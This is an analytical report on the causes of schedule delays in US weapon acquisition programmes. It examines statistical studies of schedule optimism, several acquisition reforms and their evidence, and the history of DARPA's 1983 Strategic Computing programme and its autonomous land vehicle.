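The services can also more freely understate how long a programme will take than what it will cost. The Pentagon makes an independent cost estimate for every major programme, which offsets some of the sponsors' optimism, but Tate found that officials paid no comparable attention to doubts about schedules. The Joint Staff told Van Atta and colleagues that the sponsoring service usually sets the first schedule. Glennan, Bodilly and colleagues (1993), in *Barriers to Managing Risk in Large Scale Weapons System Development Programs*, advised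 senior officials to be aware of the "intense advocacy environment" behind their subordinates' recommendations.

All this makes salesmanship plausible, but it is difficult to measure because no sponsor admits to shortening a date. Tate's substitute was to compare each planned schedule with the average for systems of the same type, such as aircraft or ships. He called the result schedule optimism:

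schedule optimism = (average cycle time − planned cycle time) / average cycle time

If similar systems take eight years on average and a new programme is scheduled to take six, its optimism is (8 − 6) / 8, or 25 percent. A programme scheduled to take longer than average has negative optimism.

Tate found that more optimistic programmes had more schedule growth, and that the growth was typically larger than the optimism. He suggested that optimism might be a symptom of a deeper problem or might have knock-on effects. But part of the difference arises because the two percentages have different denominators. If the programme in the example takes the average eight years, it is two years late on a six-year plan, so its schedule growth is 33 percent. Its optimism is 25 percent because the same two years are divided by eight instead of six.

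Dwyer repeated the comparison with more than 200 programmes. She converted the percentages into factors, took natural logarithms and fitted a straight line:

ln(growth factor) = 0.219956 + 0.122649 × ln(1 + optimism)

For a programme with no optimism, the last term is zero, so the predicted growth is 24.6 percent (a factor of e^0.219956, or 1.246). For a programme with 10 percent optimism, the predicted growth is 26.1 percent, only 1.5 percentage points more.

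Dwyer's report describes this result misleadingly, stating that a programme can expect about 26 percent schedule growth "for every ten percent" of optimism. The equation gives 27.4 percent growth for 20 percent optimism, not the 52 percent this wording suggests. It predicts nearly all of that growth even for a programme with no optimism. A programme that planned to take 50 percent longer than the average for its type would still be expected to run about 14 percent late.

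Optimism accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in schedule growth (adjusted R² = 0.03). The relationship is statistically significant, but even a weak relationship can be significant with this many programmes. When Dwyer controlled for other factors, such as the type of system and how closely the Pentagon supervised new programmes, 10 percent optimism added only about 1 percent growth.

The equation also suggests that many short plans were short for good reasons. If a programme plans to finish in four years when the average is eight, its predicted growth is 31 percent, so it would take about 5.2 years, late but still much faster than average. It may have been an easier job, such as a modest upgrade to an existing aircraft. This fits Drezner and Smith's finding that the length of a plan was not strongly associated with how the schedule turned out.

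Sponsors may still be promising unrealistically short schedules, because Tate's measure compares a plan with the average for its type, not with what the particular job required. Suppose the Air Force wants an unusually complicated satellite that should take 12 years, and promises it in eight, which is average for satellites. The promise is four years too short, but its measured optimism is zero. The weak relationship shows that optimism measured this way is a poor predictor of delay, but it doesn't show that sponsors rarely oversell their programmes.

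Tight budgets may provide a better test. Dwyer cites research by McNicol and Wu suggesting that managers understate costs when defence budgets are shrinking, to make their programmes fit. If they shortened schedules for the same reason, programmes that began in those periods should also run later. In Dwyer's data, programmes that began while the budget was growing instead had about 11 percentage points more schedule growth, although the difference was not statistically significant. She suggests that the Pentagon may estimate costs and schedules separately. Sponsors may therefore distort dates less than costs, or at least not for the same reasons.

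### Honest misjudgement

People also miss dates they sincerely believed in, a tendency called the planning fallacy. The best-known evidence comes from *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, in which Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they expected to finish their final-year theses.

On average, the students predicted they would finish their theses in 33.9 days but took 55.5, which is schedule growth of 64 percent. Only about 30 percent finished by the date they had predicted. They also predicted how long the thesis would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Their average answer was 48.6 days, about a week less than they actually needed, and only about half finished by that worst-case date.

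In a later experiment, students thought aloud while they made predictions. They mostly described how they would do the work and rarely mentioned how long earlier work had taken. In another experiment, reminding students of their past experiences removed the optimism only when they also had to explain how those experiences applied to the new task. People who predicted when somebody else would finish were not optimistic in the same way.

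These students had little to gain from misleading a researcher about a thesis, so salesmanship is an unlikely explanation. But the study covered only 37 students, each planning a few weeks of solitary work, whereas a weapon programme can occupy a team of professional planners for ten years. The study shows that honest people can be badly wrong about their own work, but we can't tell from it how much of the delay to a fighter or a submarine comes from such errors.

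Honest misjudgement differs from deliberate understatement in what the planner privately expects, which outsiders rarely see. An honest planner who announces six years expects six and would accept an even bet on it, whereas a sponsor who understates might announce six while expecting nine. The two can also mix. A service that wants a low estimate might assign the job to its most optimistic engineer, who believes the figure even though the service does not.

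Some programme dates may not rest on a real estimate. When Van Atta and colleagues asked how the Pentagon had set the schedules of six recent programmes, they had trouble finding the original documents. It was often unclear whether a date reflected when the military needed the system or when engineers could deliver it. They also cite a Pentagon analysis of a larger set of programmes, in which roughly two-thirds of the documents first describing the military's needs gave no target date for initial operational capability (IOC). In most cases the firm date was set later, but still before development began. According to Dwyer, Van Atta had called the Pentagon's first schedule estimates "analytically weak" in earlier work. If nobody recorded the reasoning behind a date, it is very hard to tell later whether the people who chose it were mistaken, dishonest or guessing.

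Estimators sometimes get blamed for changes they could not have foreseen. *An Assessment of the Inherent Optimism in Early Conceptual Designs* (Freaner, Bitten and colleagues, 2008) points out that the spacecraft NASA launches can be very different from the early design that estimators costed. If engineers add two instruments after the estimate, part of the overrun is the time it takes to build a different spacecraft. The estimate might have been quite accurate for the original design.

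### Many parts, one finish date

Even if every team estimates its own task honestly and accurately, the whole programme can still be late. Suppose five teams each build one part of a satellite at the same time, and nobody can assemble it until all five parts are ready. Each team has an 80 percent chance of finishing on time. If the teams' delays are independent, the chance that all five are on time is:

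0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33, or 33 percent.

With ten parts, the chance of being on time falls to 11 percent. For the five-part satellite to have an 80 percent chance, each team would need about a 96 percent chance of finishing its part on time. A manager who hears from every team leader that their part will probably be on time could easily conclude that the satellite probably will be too, even though it is more likely to be late.

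Real delays are not fully independent. If all five teams wait for parts from the same supplier, they will tend to be late or on time together. The chance that all five are on time is then between 33 and 80 percent.

The same problem affects averages. Suppose each team is equally likely to take 10, 12 or 14 months, so 12 months is a fair estimate for each part. The satellite has to wait for the slowest team, and with five teams there is an 87 percent chance that at least one takes 14 months. The average wait is 13.7 months. Teams that finish early do not make up for the late ones, because their parts sit in storage. When tasks follow one another, an early finish can help more if the next team is ready to start.

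Dubos and Saleh treated spacecraft as collections of technologies whose number and maturity affect the delivery date. There is little direct evidence of how much these factors delay weapon programmes. Tate found that programmes with more listed performance requirements took longer, but only among those that ran while defence budgets were growing. He suspected that the number of requirements might reflect bureaucracy more than technical difficulty. Programmes that take longer are also not necessarily late, since a good planner would allow extra time for a complicated system.

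Tate cites Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* for the rule that adding staff to a late software project makes it later. New staff have to learn the system from people who are already busy, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. Tate also cites Lawrence Putnam's work, which suggests that a software project has a natural length. A team can finish a little sooner at a higher cost, but attempts to finish much sooner generally fail.

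This matters for weapons because modern ones contain so much software. Almost every function of the F-35 fighter depends on it. Tate used a standard estimating tool to calculate how long projects should take given the amount of code they contain, and compared the results with recent software-heavy weapon programmes. The programmes almost never finished faster than calculated. This is suggestive at most, because he chose the tool's settings himself and called the resulting curve notional. If he is right, some programmes are bound to be late because their approved schedules allow less time than the software takes to develop.

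A schedule that is too short can also ruin the product. Tate describes a study of space probes by Gene Bearden of The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research organisation. Bearden scored each probe for complexity and found that more complex probes took longer to develop. Nearly all the missions that failed, completely or partly, were ones NASA had tried to develop faster than their complexity suggested was possible.

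### Changing requirements and unstable funding

The military can also change its requirements. If it asks for a longer range after engineers have designed a missile, the missile may need a larger motor, a new casing and another round of tests. The same request would cause much less delay if it came before the design was finished.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) reported that 63 percent of programmes had changed their requirements after development began. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an air power think tank, found that the most common recurring problem in a set of case studies was poor communication between the government and its contractors. Another was large changes in requirements and the accompanying funding instability, which led to delays once production began. These problems often occurred together, and they did not always fully explain why a programme had struggled.

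Changes to requirements can result from delays as well as cause them. If a radar cannot reach its promised range, the military may accept a shorter range to avoid waiting another two years. A researcher counting requirement changes might then blame this one for the programme's delay, although it probably saved time.

Unstable funding has the same problem. If Congress cuts a programme's budget for one year, the manager may have to postpone tests or let engineers go, and rebuilding the team later takes time. But Congress may also cut a programme because it is already late and cannot spend its money as quickly as planned. Van Atta and colleagues found it hard to tell whether the delay or the funding problem came first. Among their six programmes, the only clear case of a funding problem causing delay was the Navy's Next Generation Jammer, which is meant to disrupt enemy radar. Even there, a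 protest over the contract award had first held up the work and led to the funding problem.

Dwyer found that the overall defence budget had no significant effect on schedules, but this is weak evidence about whether funding cuts delay individual programmes, because a programme can lose money while the total grows. She also notes that programmes spend mostly from the research and development budget before initial operational capability (IOC), and that this budget has been much steadier than the total.

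Protests, rewritten contracts and other administrative problems usually delay programmes by months, not years, according to Van Atta and colleagues. One Air Force radar may have been an exception, because a lawsuit over it was still under way. A delay of a few months matters on a four-year programme, but it can't explain why some programmes run five years late.

### Which causes are best supported?

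Immature technology is the cause with the best evidence, because the average delay in the NASA programmes was longer at each lower level of starting maturity. The spacecraft sample is small, and GAO's weapon figures measure costs rather than delays, but both support this explanation and the mechanism is easy to understand. The parallel-task effect is mathematically certain, since a system that needs every part must wait for the slowest, but how much delay it adds to a typical weapon is unknown.

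Salesmanship and honest misjudgement very likely both contribute, but researchers cannot yet separate them or say how much delay either causes.

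## Which acquisition reforms were tried, and did schedules improve?

The Pentagon and Congress have been reforming how the US buys weapons since the 1960s, and there is no clear evidence that any of the reforms made programmes more punctual. The reform with the best evidence is testing the technology before committing to full development. After the Pentagon began doing this in 1969, average growth in unit costs roughly halved, but it changed its contracts at the same time, which may also have helped. Nobody has shown a similar improvement in schedules. Closer supervision by senior Pentagon officials is associated with shorter and somewhat more reliable schedules, although this finding is fragile. The evidence on alarms for rising costs and on five-year time limits is weak or discouraging.

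Most evaluations measured costs and not dates. This is a serious gap, because researchers disagree about whether cost overruns and delays go together.

### Who should review a programme?

Reformers have argued for six decades about whether the power to continue or stop a programme should belong to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the mainly civilian staff at the top of the Pentagon, or to the service that wants the weapon (the Army, Navy or Air Force).

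The case for central review is that a service competing for money has reasons to promise an early date, and an outsider can refuse to accept it. Delegation is meant to save the time that reviews take. Dwyer cites a GAO study of 24 programmes whose staff took two years on average to complete the steps for one milestone review, and spent 5,600 working days documenting them. Each review did not necessarily delay a weapon by two years, since engineers can often keep working while their colleagues prepare the documents.

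The Pentagon has alternated between the two approaches. The table uses the dates in *Cycle-times and Cycles of Acquisition Reform* (Dwyer, Tidwell and colleagues, April 2020), a conference paper that preceded Dwyer's full report in September. The last two columns give the type of oversight that the paper and the report each assigned to the period.

| Period | Main change | April version | September version |
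|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–69 | Defense Secretary Robert McNamara took control of the services' budgets | Delegated | Central |
| 1970–80 | Deputy Secretary David Packard set up a council to review programmes at milestones, and Secretary Harold Brown later tightened control | Central | Delegated under Packard, central under Brown |
| 1981–89 | Deputy Secretary Frank Carlucci cut the milestones needing the council's approval from four to two | Delegated | Delegated |
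| 1990–93 | A new under secretary and review board took charge | Central | Central |
| 1994–2007 | The services handed much of the management to contractors | Delegated | Delegated |
| 2008–16 | Congress strengthened the early reviews | Central | Central |
| 2017 onwards | Congress returned most milestone decisions to the services | Delegated | Delegated |

In the September report, Dwyer found that programmes begun under delegated oversight took 15.6 months longer on average to reach initial operational capability (IOC), and their schedules grew by 15.6 percentage points more (the matching numbers are a coincidence). If oversight made no difference, a gap this large in time to IOC would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. For schedule growth the figure is 7 percent, which narrowly misses the usual 5 percent standard. The gap in schedule growth stayed at about 15 percent after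 Dwyer allowed for the type of system, the optimism of the original schedule and whether the programme had finished.

Dwyer concludes that central reviews take time but do not noticeably slow programmes down, probably because the technology determines how long the work takes. She suggests the reviews may even help by stopping the services from selling programmes with unrealistic dates.

In the April version, Dwyer and colleagues also found that programmes begun under central oversight were faster and had less schedule growth, but only the difference in schedule growth was statistically significant (p = 0.04, compared with p = 0.17 for cycle time). In the September version, only the difference in cycle time was significant. The two versions used different statistical tests and classified most of the first 20 years differently. Both classifications are defensible, because McNamara controlled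 the budgets tightly but had his staff review each programme only twice, while Packard created a powerful review council but left the services to run their programmes between reviews. Central oversight looked better in both versions, which is somewhat reassuring, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

A before-and-after comparison also can't isolate the effect of oversight. Dwyer studied more than 200 programmes, but they began in only a handful of periods, and all the programmes in one period faced the same budgets, contract rules and staff shortages. If programmes from one period ran late for some other reason, the group that includes them will look worse. Between 1994 and 2007, for example, the Pentagon cut its acquisition workforce by nearly half and let contractors largely supervise themselves. Delays in programmes from those years may have had little to do with whether a service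 or the secretary's staff held the milestone reviews.

Two other research groups found no link between reform periods and results. At the Institute for Defense Analyses, McNicol and colleagues compared the costs of 151 programmes begun in five periods between 1970 and 2007, each with its own set of rules. Average growth in unit cost (the cost of developing and buying a system, divided by the number bought) ranged from 19 to 66 percent across the periods. But programmes within each period varied so much that the differences between periods were not statistically significant.

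The budget mattered more. Average unit cost growth was 35 and 53 percent for programmes begun in the two periods of tight budgets, and 12 and 7 percent for those begun in the two periods when money was easier to get. But in Dwyer's data, programmes begun while the budget was growing had, if anything, more schedule growth. A reform that controls costs may therefore not keep programmes on schedule.

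The other group, Light, Leonard and colleagues at RAND, wrote *Benchmarking Schedules for Major Defense Acquisition Programs*. According to Dwyer, they could not link changes in programme outcomes to reform periods either. Dwyer objects that both groups compared individual periods and did not look for mechanisms that several periods shared. Her objection is fair, because combining periods makes a real effect easier to detect. But someone has to decide which periods belong together, and the two versions of her own work disagree on that.

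Central review probably does little harm to the schedules of very large programmes and may make their dates more reliable. This may not be true of smaller programmes, which are not in Dwyer's data. Wong, Younossi and colleagues (2022) reviewed 35 years of RAND research in *Improving Defense Acquisition* and recommended delegating authority for programmes with short timelines.

### Cost alarms

Since the early 1980s, a law called the Nunn-McCurdy Act has required the Pentagon to tell Congress when a major programme's unit cost rises too far. The idea is that public embarrassment and the threat of cancellation will discourage low estimates and poor management. Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* sets out two levels:

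- A significant breach is an increase of 15 percent over the current baseline or 30 percent over the original one.
- A critical breach is an increase of 25 percent over the current baseline or 50 percent over the original one. The Pentagon then has to cancel the programme unless the Secretary of Defense certifies that it should continue.

The original baseline is meant to limit the benefit of rebaselining. Suppose a missile's original baseline is $1 million, and the Pentagon later raises the current baseline to $1.3 million. Under the current baseline alone, the cost could rise to $1.625 million before the breach became critical, but under the original baseline it becomes critical at $1.5 million.

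The law has no equivalent threshold for time. If the missile is five years late but its unit cost has not risen, there is no breach. Delays often cost money, so some late programmes may breach the cost threshold, but programmes that are on schedule can breach it too. If the Pentagon buys fewer missiles, for example, the development cost is spread over fewer of them and the unit cost rises.

There is little evidence that the law works even for costs. Dwyer cites a 2010 study by Gansler, Lucyshyn and Spiers, which found that the law had no significant effect on programme outcomes. The Pentagon's own analysis found significantly fewer breaches after 2009, but the law had been in force for more than 25 years by then, so something else must have changed.

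One problem is that the warning comes late. Wong and colleagues summarised the causes of breaches in eight programmes, and immature technology or unexpected complexity contributed in five of them. By the time such a problem shows up in the unit cost, the Pentagon has usually been committed to the technology for years. Four of the eight programmes breached the limits more than once, but the researchers had chosen some of them for that reason, so the sample can't show how often a first breach leads to a second.

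Cancellation is also a weak threat when the Pentagon thinks it cannot do without the weapon. In January 2024, the Air Force reported a critical breach for Sentinel, which is to replace its ageing land-based nuclear missiles. The estimated cost had risen by nearly $35 billion to more than $129 billion, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). The Air Force is restructuring the programme.

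### Fly before you buy

Under McNamara, the Pentagon had used fixed-price contracts that covered development, production and usually some of the support. Companies therefore had to commit to a price for the finished weapon before they had developed it.

Packard ended this practice in 1969 and discouraged fixed prices for development. He also added a phase in which engineers had to show that the critical technology worked before full development began. He called the policy "fly before you buy".

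In *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, McNicol (2018) estimated that average unit cost growth fell from about 74 percent before these reforms to 37 percent after them. Most of the improvement came from far fewer programmes with disastrous overruns, not from smaller overruns on ordinary programmes. The gain lasted for at least four decades, and none of the many later changes up to 2009 reduced cost growth significantly further.

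The reduction in cost growth after Packard's changes is the strongest result for any of the reforms, but earlier researchers disagreed about it. A 1979 RAND study found that the changes had reduced cost growth, and a 1980 Institute for Defense Analyses study found that they had not. In 1993 another RAND team argued that the apparent benefit disappeared after accounting for how long programmes lasted. McNicol accounted for both programme length and budgets, and the benefit remained significant.

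It is also unclear how much early testing contributed. McNicol attributes a substantial part of the improvement to the change in contracts alone. He thinks the new phase and more rigorous reviews probably made the original cost estimates more realistic. This is plausible but hard to confirm from a single reform.

There is no sign that schedules improved as much. RAND researchers had found that 1960s programmes slipped by only about 15 percent on average, so schedules may have had less room to improve than costs. Still, the policy addresses the best-supported cause of delay, immature technology, and the spacecraft figures suggest that programmes keep to their schedules better when they wait for their technology to mature. But if engineers spend three years proving the technology and then finish a four-year programme on schedule, its users have still waited seven years.

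### Independent estimates and early checks

McNicol's breakdown of the remaining cost growth suggests where a further reform might help. For programmes begun between 1987 and 2002, he estimated that the average overrun of 37 percent consisted of:

- 21 percentage points from unrealistic assumptions in the original baseline
- 12 points from decisions to buy a more capable weapon
- 4 points from bad management and outside events

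If this is roughly right, better management during development could remove only a small part of the overrun, while a more honest estimate at the start could remove over half. The final bill might not fall by much, because a realistic estimate mostly includes costs that were coming anyway. But a smaller overrun would be enough for someone who wants to know whether to believe an estimate.

Congress and the Pentagon have made two major attempts to strengthen decisions at the start of programmes. The first followed a presidential commission that Packard chaired in 1986. Congress created an under secretary to oversee all acquisition, and the services appointed senior officials to manage groups of programmes. The Pentagon did not fully carry out these changes until about 1990.

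The commission's reforms seem to have had little effect on cost growth. According to Dwyer, a 1999 study by Christensen, Searle and Vickery found that cost growth appeared to increase after the reforms. Data from McNicol and colleagues show a similar pattern, with average unit cost growth of 19 percent for programmes begun between 1983 and 1989 and 36 percent for those begun between 1990 and 1993. But money was easy to get for much of the earlier period and tight throughout the later one. Programmes begun from 1987 to 1989, when money was already tight but the reforms had not yet started, had average growth of 34 percent, almost the same as afterwards. This comparison is rough because the 1987–1989 and 1990–1993 groups contain only 11 programmes each.

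Wong and colleagues cite RAND research which found that the 1986 reforms also left civilians in charge of buying weapons and military officers in charge of deciding what the weapons must do. As a side effect, this division may have made it harder to drop a demanding requirement when it threatens the schedule.

The second attempt was the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009. It set up or strengthened Pentagon offices for independent cost estimates, testing during development and systems engineering (making the parts of a system work together). An earlier law already required officials to certify at milestone B that a programme's technology was mature enough and its cost and schedule were sound.

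Evaluations of this act conflict. The Department of Defense's *Performance of Defense Acquisition System 2015* (2015) reported that cost growth was generally at or better than historical levels, though some programmes still did very badly. A year later the department reported a statistically significant fall in cost growth since 2009. But the department was assessing its own performance, and Wong and colleagues point to other analyses in which some programmes still had serious cost and schedule problems. The Congressional Research Service treated the act's effect as an open question for Congress.

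Dwyer provides the best evidence on schedules. Programmes begun in the years around the act were significantly faster and had significantly less schedule growth than those begun in the previous period (p = 0.02 for both). However, these were also the youngest programmes in her data, so the improvement could shrink a lot as the slow ones finish.

The independent estimates also concentrated on cost. Tate found that nobody paid comparable attention to doubts about schedules. Having independent estimators forecast a programme's finish date, and letting them block an unrealistic one, is therefore a promising remedy that the Pentagon has barely tried.

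According to the Lexington Institute's *Does IDA Study Prove That AT&L Is Unnecessary?*, Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisition chief for much of this period, testified that "there is no single reform or even package of reforms" that would dramatically change the results. He had cited the finding by McNicol and colleagues that budgets mattered more than rules.

### A five-year limit

By 2015 Congress was more worried about speed, so it created the middle tier of acquisition (MTA), a fast track that lets programmes skip much of the usual process for setting requirements and reviewing progress. In return, they are supposed to produce a working prototype or finish fielding new equipment within five years.

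A time limit could improve schedules by forcing programmes to attempt less. If the Army has only five years, it has to leave out anything that will take ten. But this works only if someone rejects projects that will take longer, and the Pentagon often did not. GAO found in July 2026 that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the fast track between 2018 and 2025 had immature technology when they entered. Some of it was at technology readiness level (TRL) 3 or 4, which means researchers had tested it only in the laboratory.

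Another 11 programmes began without identifying which of their technologies were critical. One was the XM30, an armoured infantry vehicle. The Army put it on the fast track in 2018 but did not identify its critical technologies until seven years later, when several turned out to be immature.

Ambiguity in the Pentagon's policy is partly to blame. Under the policy, the fast track is not for programmes that mainly develop technology, but programmes may use it to mature a capability before moving to another route. GAO recommended that the Pentagon either require mature technology at the start or develop immature technology separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

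The fast track's time limit covers only the time a programme spends on it, so a programme can meet the limit and still be years from delivering a weapon. Several programmes have left the fast track without usable equipment. The Navy's programme for an air-launched hypersonic anti-ship missile ended ahead of schedule because the Navy cancelled it.

Two Air Force programmes show how much results can differ. The F-15EX fighter entered the fast track with all its critical technologies at TRL 7 or higher and moved to full-rate production within five years. The programme to replace the B-52 bomber's engines left the fast track for the normal route and started development there later than planned. It now expects to need another seven years to provide an initial capability, which would bring the total to 14 years.

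The contrast fits the evidence that mature technology keeps programmes on schedule, but it does not isolate the effect of mature technology. The F-15EX is a new version of a fighter the Air Force has flown since the 1970s, so it was probably an easier job in other ways too.

The five-year period can also start after the decision to fast-track a programme. The Pentagon put the XM30 on the fast track in 2018 but counted the five years from 2021, when it first committed money, as its rules allow for the earliest fast-track programmes. Anyone counting from 2018 would have expected a result three years sooner.

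Dwyer had warned about this problem in 2020. The average major programme took 6.9 years, so she saw little reason to expect similar programmes to finish in five unless the Pentagon made them simpler. Of the system types she studied, only vehicles had typically been quick enough.

The fast track may still have saved time. GAO did not compare these programmes with similar ones on the normal route, where the B-52 engines might have taken even longer. But the five-year figure is a poor guide to when a weapon will be ready, particularly if its technology is immature at the start.

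### Deliver a smaller version first

GAO instead favours what it calls iterative development. The developer first delivers a minimum viable product, the simplest version that users would find worth having, and then improves it in later versions, adding new technology only once it is ready.

GAO based this advice on successful companies. They reconsider each product's purpose, value and target date at least every six months, and they hold back most of the money until they have a proven design for the first version. If a component is not working, they drop it early.

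This should make the first date easier to meet because fewer things have to go right. In the earlier example, a satellite with five parts, each with an 80 percent chance of being on time, had a 33 percent chance of being on time as a whole. A first version that needed only two of the parts would have a 64 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8). But the date for the complete satellite would be no more certain than before, so someone who needs all five parts would gain little from getting the first version on time.

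Few weapon programmes have adopted the approach. Of the 48 programmes that GAO questioned, 16 had developed or planned to develop a minimum viable product that met all of GAO's criteria, and another ten met some of the criteria. Even among the 23 fast-track programmes, 14 had no plans for a minimum viable product.

The evidence that successful companies' practices would work for weapons is mostly indirect. GAO chose 14 companies partly because they were innovative and financially successful, and did not check whether less successful companies worked in the same way. If they did, these practices would not explain the difference in success. Companies can also release an imperfect phone and fix it next year, which is harder to do with a submarine.

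Dwyer found that upgrades tended to reach initial operational capability faster, so dividing a large job into several smaller ones probably gets something useful into service sooner. But upgrades did not have significantly less schedule growth, so smaller steps may make programmes faster without making their dates more accurate.

McNicol notes that Pentagon policy has broadly favoured upgrading existing weapons over starting new ones since at least 1981, under a series of different names.

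Making several versions is also not enough by itself. The Army has been trying since 2018 to develop augmented-reality headsets for soldiers in close combat, and soldiers cannot yet use any of the three versions in operations. The Army bought nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions, which GAO says will go into storage, apart from some that the Army may use for tests. The first version should have been a cheap way to find out what soldiers needed, and the Army would have learned much the same from a few hundred headsets.

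The Pentagon sometimes turns to gradual improvement because an ambitious plan has failed. In April 2026 the Space Force finally cancelled OCX, the new GPS control system, and will improve the existing one instead. As a result, satellites already in orbit can't use some of their most advanced features.

### The latest reforms

In November 2025 the Pentagon published its Acquisition Transformation Strategy, which takes up several of these ideas. According to GAO, the Pentagon plans to:

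- use plans for maturing technology to oversee programmes on the fast track
- build weapons from modules that engineers can replace separately
- judge proposed solutions partly by feedback from the soldiers, sailors and pilots who would use them
- manage related weapons as a group, instead of one programme at a time

Congress passed related reforms in its defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. The plan for maturing technology looks the most useful for schedules, because it addresses the main weakness of the fast track. But the strategy also suggests that readiness checks on fast-track prototypes could focus solely on whether the parts work together, which would be risky unless each part had already been shown to work.

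It is too early to judge the results. A programme that starts development in 2026 and takes the median 6.6 years will reach IOC in 2032 or 2033, and slow programmes will take much longer. The Pentagon may begin new reforms before then. The six reform periods between 1961 and 2016 lasted about nine years on average, and the shortest lasted four. Wong and colleagues complain that new reforms often repeat earlier ones that nobody had fully assessed, and advise the Pentagon to leave a reform in place long enough to find out whether it worked.

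## Did defence programmes that resembled research keep their dates?

The defence programme that most resembled alignment research kept many of its early dates but never reached its goal. In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk technology for the Pentagon, published a dated plan for machine intelligence. It dropped the most visible part of the plan within five years and later changed the goal. By contrast, the Navy's Polaris missile submarine went to sea more than two years ahead of its first schedule. But the Navy knew roughly how to build Polaris, and it could accept a shorter-range missile to save time.

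Most of the programmes behind the delay statistics are closer to Polaris than to DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, because their engineers were turning known ideas into a product. Strategic Computing needed ideas that nobody had yet.

### A schedule for machine intelligence

The plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), budgeted $50 million for 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986. The five-year total was $600 million according to its summary and $500 million according to its main text. Most of the money was for faster computers and better software, which three military projects would put to use:

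- An autonomous land vehicle would scout up to 50 km across country, choosing its own route and driving at up to 60 km/h.
- A pilot's associate would advise a fighter pilot on threats, tactics and faults in the aircraft, and would understand speech.
- A naval battle management system would help a commander guess what the enemy intended, compare possible responses and write the orders.

DARPA also set dates for the abilities that these projects would need:

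| Fiscal year | Vision | Speech recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Simple terrain and crude objects | 100 words from one known speaker, in severe noise |
| 1988 | Matching landmarks to a map in simple terrain | Sentences using 1,000 words, adapting to the speaker, in little noise |
| 1989 | None | 200 words of connected speech from any speaker, in severe noise |
| 1990 | Landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | None |
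| 1992 | Reconnaissance in a changing environment | Sentences using 10,000 words from any speaker, in moderate noise |

The plan also set goals for programs that understand ordinary English and for expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. A typical expert system in 1983 had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 of them per second. DARPA thought the land vehicle would need 6,500 rules and have to apply 7,000 per second, and it wanted systems to eventually have 30,000 rules.

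According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA set many of these targets with the needs of the three projects in mind, so the targets partly reflected what the military would find useful. Some of the technical estimates were also very rough. In one passage DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, and in another it put the long-term requirement at a trillion.

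*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned but stopped funding before it was finished, describes how the agency chose the vehicle's dates. Clinton Kelly, the manager responsible, asked vision researchers for a reasonable schedule and found their answers far too conservative, so he "sort of added twenty percent" to their numbers. The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised on a schedule that Kelly still thought too easy and the researchers thought too hard. Kelly wanted difficult dates because he expected that pressure would speed up the research.

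### What the land vehicle did

DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build the vehicle, a windowless box on eight wheels with a video camera on top. The software searched each image for the edges of the road, calculated a line down the middle and steered along it. Later in 1985, the vehicle also got a laser scanner that measured the distance to whatever was in front.

The table compares what the vehicle did with the plan's targets, as summarised in the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002).

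| Year | Planned | Demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Drive on roads at up to 10 km/h | May: 1 km of road at about 3.5 km/h. November: passed a test that required 10 km/h on a straight road |
| 1986 | Begin avoiding fixed obstacles on roads | 4 km of road at 10 km/h. The successful obstacle tests came in 1987 |
| 1987 | Begin driving off-road at up to 5 km/h | August: first cross-country drive, in a series of trials at 3.5 to 5 km/h. November: up to 20 km/h on a road, and up to 8 km/h around plastic bins |
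| 1989 | Drive off-road at 10 km/h | Nothing, because DARPA had cancelled the vehicle in April 1988 |
| 1990 | Drive on roads at 80 km/h | Nothing |

Anyone assessing the project in early November 1987 would have recorded one delay of about a year and several successes. The successes were real achievements, because nobody had deliberately driven a robotic vehicle off-road before. Around 1980, a Stanford robot that used a camera to avoid obstacles had needed about five hours to travel 30 metres.

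But the vehicle could do much less than its speeds suggest. In the first test, it was allowed to drive up to a quarter of the course without using its camera. For the cross-country trials, the team chose routes with no obstacles too small for the sensors to detect, and the vehicle still completed only about 75 percent of its runs. The National Research Council warned that these speeds were not a guide to performance in unknown terrain.

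Martin's engineers had trouble even on roads. Shadows confused the software, and so did dirt left by other vehicles and the glitter of low autumn sun on pebbles in the road surface. The engineers had expected to find one program that could follow any road, but each program worked only in certain conditions. One assumed the ground was flat. Its replacement coped with hills but failed on bends. The next handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

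The deadlines probably made this worse. With a demonstration every few months, Martin chose whatever method would pass the next one and had little time to try the researchers' riskier ideas. DARPA also intended the vehicle to use the results of a separate vision research programme, but several groups in that programme did not receive contracts until after the first demonstration, so Martin had to rely mostly on equipment it could buy.

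On 6 November 1987, the day after the vehicle's most successful road test, a panel of officials and researchers visited the site. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University praised Martin's efforts but called the project "too much demo-driven". DARPA then quietly abandoned the remaining milestones and cancelled the vehicle five months later, having spent more than $13 million on the first phase. The Army had never shown much interest. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target.

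Dated demonstrations are usually a good sign, because outsiders can check them. But in this programme they measured how well Martin could prepare for a known course, which turned out to be a poor guide to whether anyone was close to solving machine vision.

### Speech, ships and expert systems

Speech recognition went much better. By 1987 a Carnegie Mellon system recognised a 1,000-word vocabulary with 95 percent accuracy, a year before the planned date, though processing took ten times as long as the speech itself. Pilots tested a 200-word Texas Instruments system in F-16 fighters. These systems reached the planned vocabulary sizes early, but may not have met the plan's other conditions, such as working in real time or with any speaker. Roland and Shiman conclude that speech recognition achieved its numerical goals, partly because it could run on more powerful computers.

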